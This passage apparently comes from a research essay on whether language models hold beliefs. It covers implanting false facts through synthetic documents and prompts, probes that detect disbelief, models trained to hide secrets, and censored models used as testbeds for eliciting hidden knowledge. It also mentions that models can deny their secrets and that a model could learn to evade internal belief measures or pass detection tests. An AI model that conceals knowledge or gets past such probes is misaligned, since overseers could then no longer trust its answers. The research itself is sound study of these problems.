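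### Facts implanted by training

A developer can also try to change what a model believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took a false fact for granted. They compared this with stating the fact in a persuasive prompt and with editing the model's weights directly. In most experiments they implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, and they used 24 false facts of four kinds:

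- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia's withdrawing its application to join BRICS in January 2025;
- conceivable but false events from before then, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson's rejecting a move to LIV Golf in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- flagrant errors, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

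"Believe It or Not" (Slocum et al., 2025) measured "belief depth" by whether a model used an implanted fact in other tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal states resembled those for things it had learned in ordinary training.

One false fact was that cakes usually bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test how widely models applied this fact, the researchers asked for smart-oven code, safety rules for a bakery and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on the fact only indirectly because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Models that had trained on documents or read a persuasive prompt generally used the false fact, though less often in practical tasks when it was blatantly wrong. Models with edited weights rarely used it.

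Training on documents was the only method that produced beliefs that usually survived a challenge. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on a false fact and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. The document-trained models mostly kept believing all but the least plausible facts, while the prompted models often stopped believing them. In a separate test on six facts, letting a reasoning model think for up to about 1,200 tokens made little difference.

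Some models treated a claim as true in one setting but not in another. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case of believing.

There were two kinds of internal test. One used a standard truth probe, trained on unrelated true and false statements, which usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false. This held for both prompted and document-trained models, although the prompted models abandoned the implanted fact more easily when challenged. The researchers conclude from this that the prompted models never really believed it. That may be too quick, since a person can believe something on someone's word and change her mind when another person argues against it.

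For the stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and included 20 facts it already knew. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it could not distinguish true events from any of the false events dated after the training data ended, or from three of the five dated before.

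The model did not necessarily disbelieve the falsehoods that the probe detected. The probe responded partly to how normal a text seemed, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The false facts that the probe missed are also limited evidence of belief, because the test covered only linear probes and a small number of facts.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to accept any fact placed in a marked section of its prompt. They counted a response as showing belief if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about facts not used in training, Qwen3 8B did this 9 per cent of the time beforehand, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

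Part of this rise may be a change in how the model talks about its sources. When the original model gave answers consistent with a fact in the prompt, it almost always said where the fact came from. A person who says "according to the encyclopedia" may still believe it, so the original model's low rate is weak evidence of disbelief. When a user pushed back, the model trained with the new method kept its answer more often than the original did, but less often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

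Sutradhar and Roger looked for hidden disbelief using Gurnee and colleagues' method for finding words a model is in a position to say. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the middle layers. These words appeared strongly when the original model had a false fact in its prompt. In the trained model, they were about as weak for the false fact as for a true one.

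They then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source, which raised some of the scores further. But as they acknowledge, this made the scores harder to trust. A model rewarded for acting on a fact may do so without accepting it. The internal measure is some protection because the rewards did not target it directly, but a model could also learn not to activate words like "false" without accepting the fact.

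Training on false documents can also have wider effects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, while the model trained on many facts kept most of it. If training makes a model more likely to call anything real, its acceptance of one false fact is weaker evidence of anything specific to that fact.

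### From built cases to ordinary training

Training a model to hold known content can make that content too easy or too hard to find. For an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models on little besides the secret. This biased the models' activations towards the secret and made decoding unrealistically effective, so the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. Cooney and colleagues found that the gender models had not fully learned what they were supposed to conceal. A detector's score on models trained this way could therefore overstate or understate how well it would do on others.

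Researchers can test some of these methods on models not built for research. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied open models from Chinese developers, who train them to censor politically sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse questions on these subjects or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly. The researchers wrote 90 questions and listed more than 1,500 facts that a full set of answers could include.

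Across ten answers to each question, one Qwen3 model correctly supplied 26 per cent of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it supplied 73 per cent. Putnam's super-Spartans raised a problem for dispositionalists, who need to distinguish training that uncovers a belief from training that teaches one. This result helps with that problem because the honesty examples contained none of the missing facts, so the model must already have had them.

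Other results carried over less consistently. Probes trained on unrelated true statements could pick out many of the censored models' false answers. They did about as well as asking the model to check the answer in the smaller of the two Qwen3 models, and worse in the larger one. One text-only method that had revealed the gender models' secret more than nine times out of ten made the censored models' answers less honest. Casademunt and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoders were of little use, although they had done better than the other activation-based methods on user gender.

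The ranking of methods on built models is therefore a poor guide to what will work on others. However, in both the built models and the censored ones, information missing from direct answers usually appeared in other outputs. In the simplest example, a censored model could judge its own false answers almost as accurately as an uncensored model could, as long as the researchers presented them as another model's work.

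Even the censored models are an imperfect guide to unintended concealment. Their developers trained them to censor particular subjects, so researchers knew where to look. A model that learned to hide something as a side effect of its rewards might hide it more thoroughly, and researchers would have no list of facts to check. The implanted facts, at least the plausible ones, come closest to what a model learns in ordinary training. But the models state those facts openly, so the experiments are better evidence about measures of belief than about ways to find concealed beliefs.

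These experiments limit how far researchers can trust a model's consistent answers. The gender models could deny their secret each time someone asked, without playing a role or having any visible incentive to lie. If a developer may have trained a model to deny something, researchers should also test it on tasks where the information would be useful, such as the French translation. They should challenge its answers too, since models that were role-playing or had only shallow training often changed their answers when someone disagreed, though a model may also give up a belief it really held.

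Suppose three models answer that Sydney is the capital of Australia. One has learned to conceal that the capital is Canberra, one is playing a confused tourist, and one was trained on thousands of false documents. The first might still answer that foreign embassies are in Canberra, the second might drop its answer when challenged, and the third might keep its answer and add that the embassies are in Sydney. A researcher could use these outputs to distinguish the models, unless their developers had also rewarded them for passing those tests.
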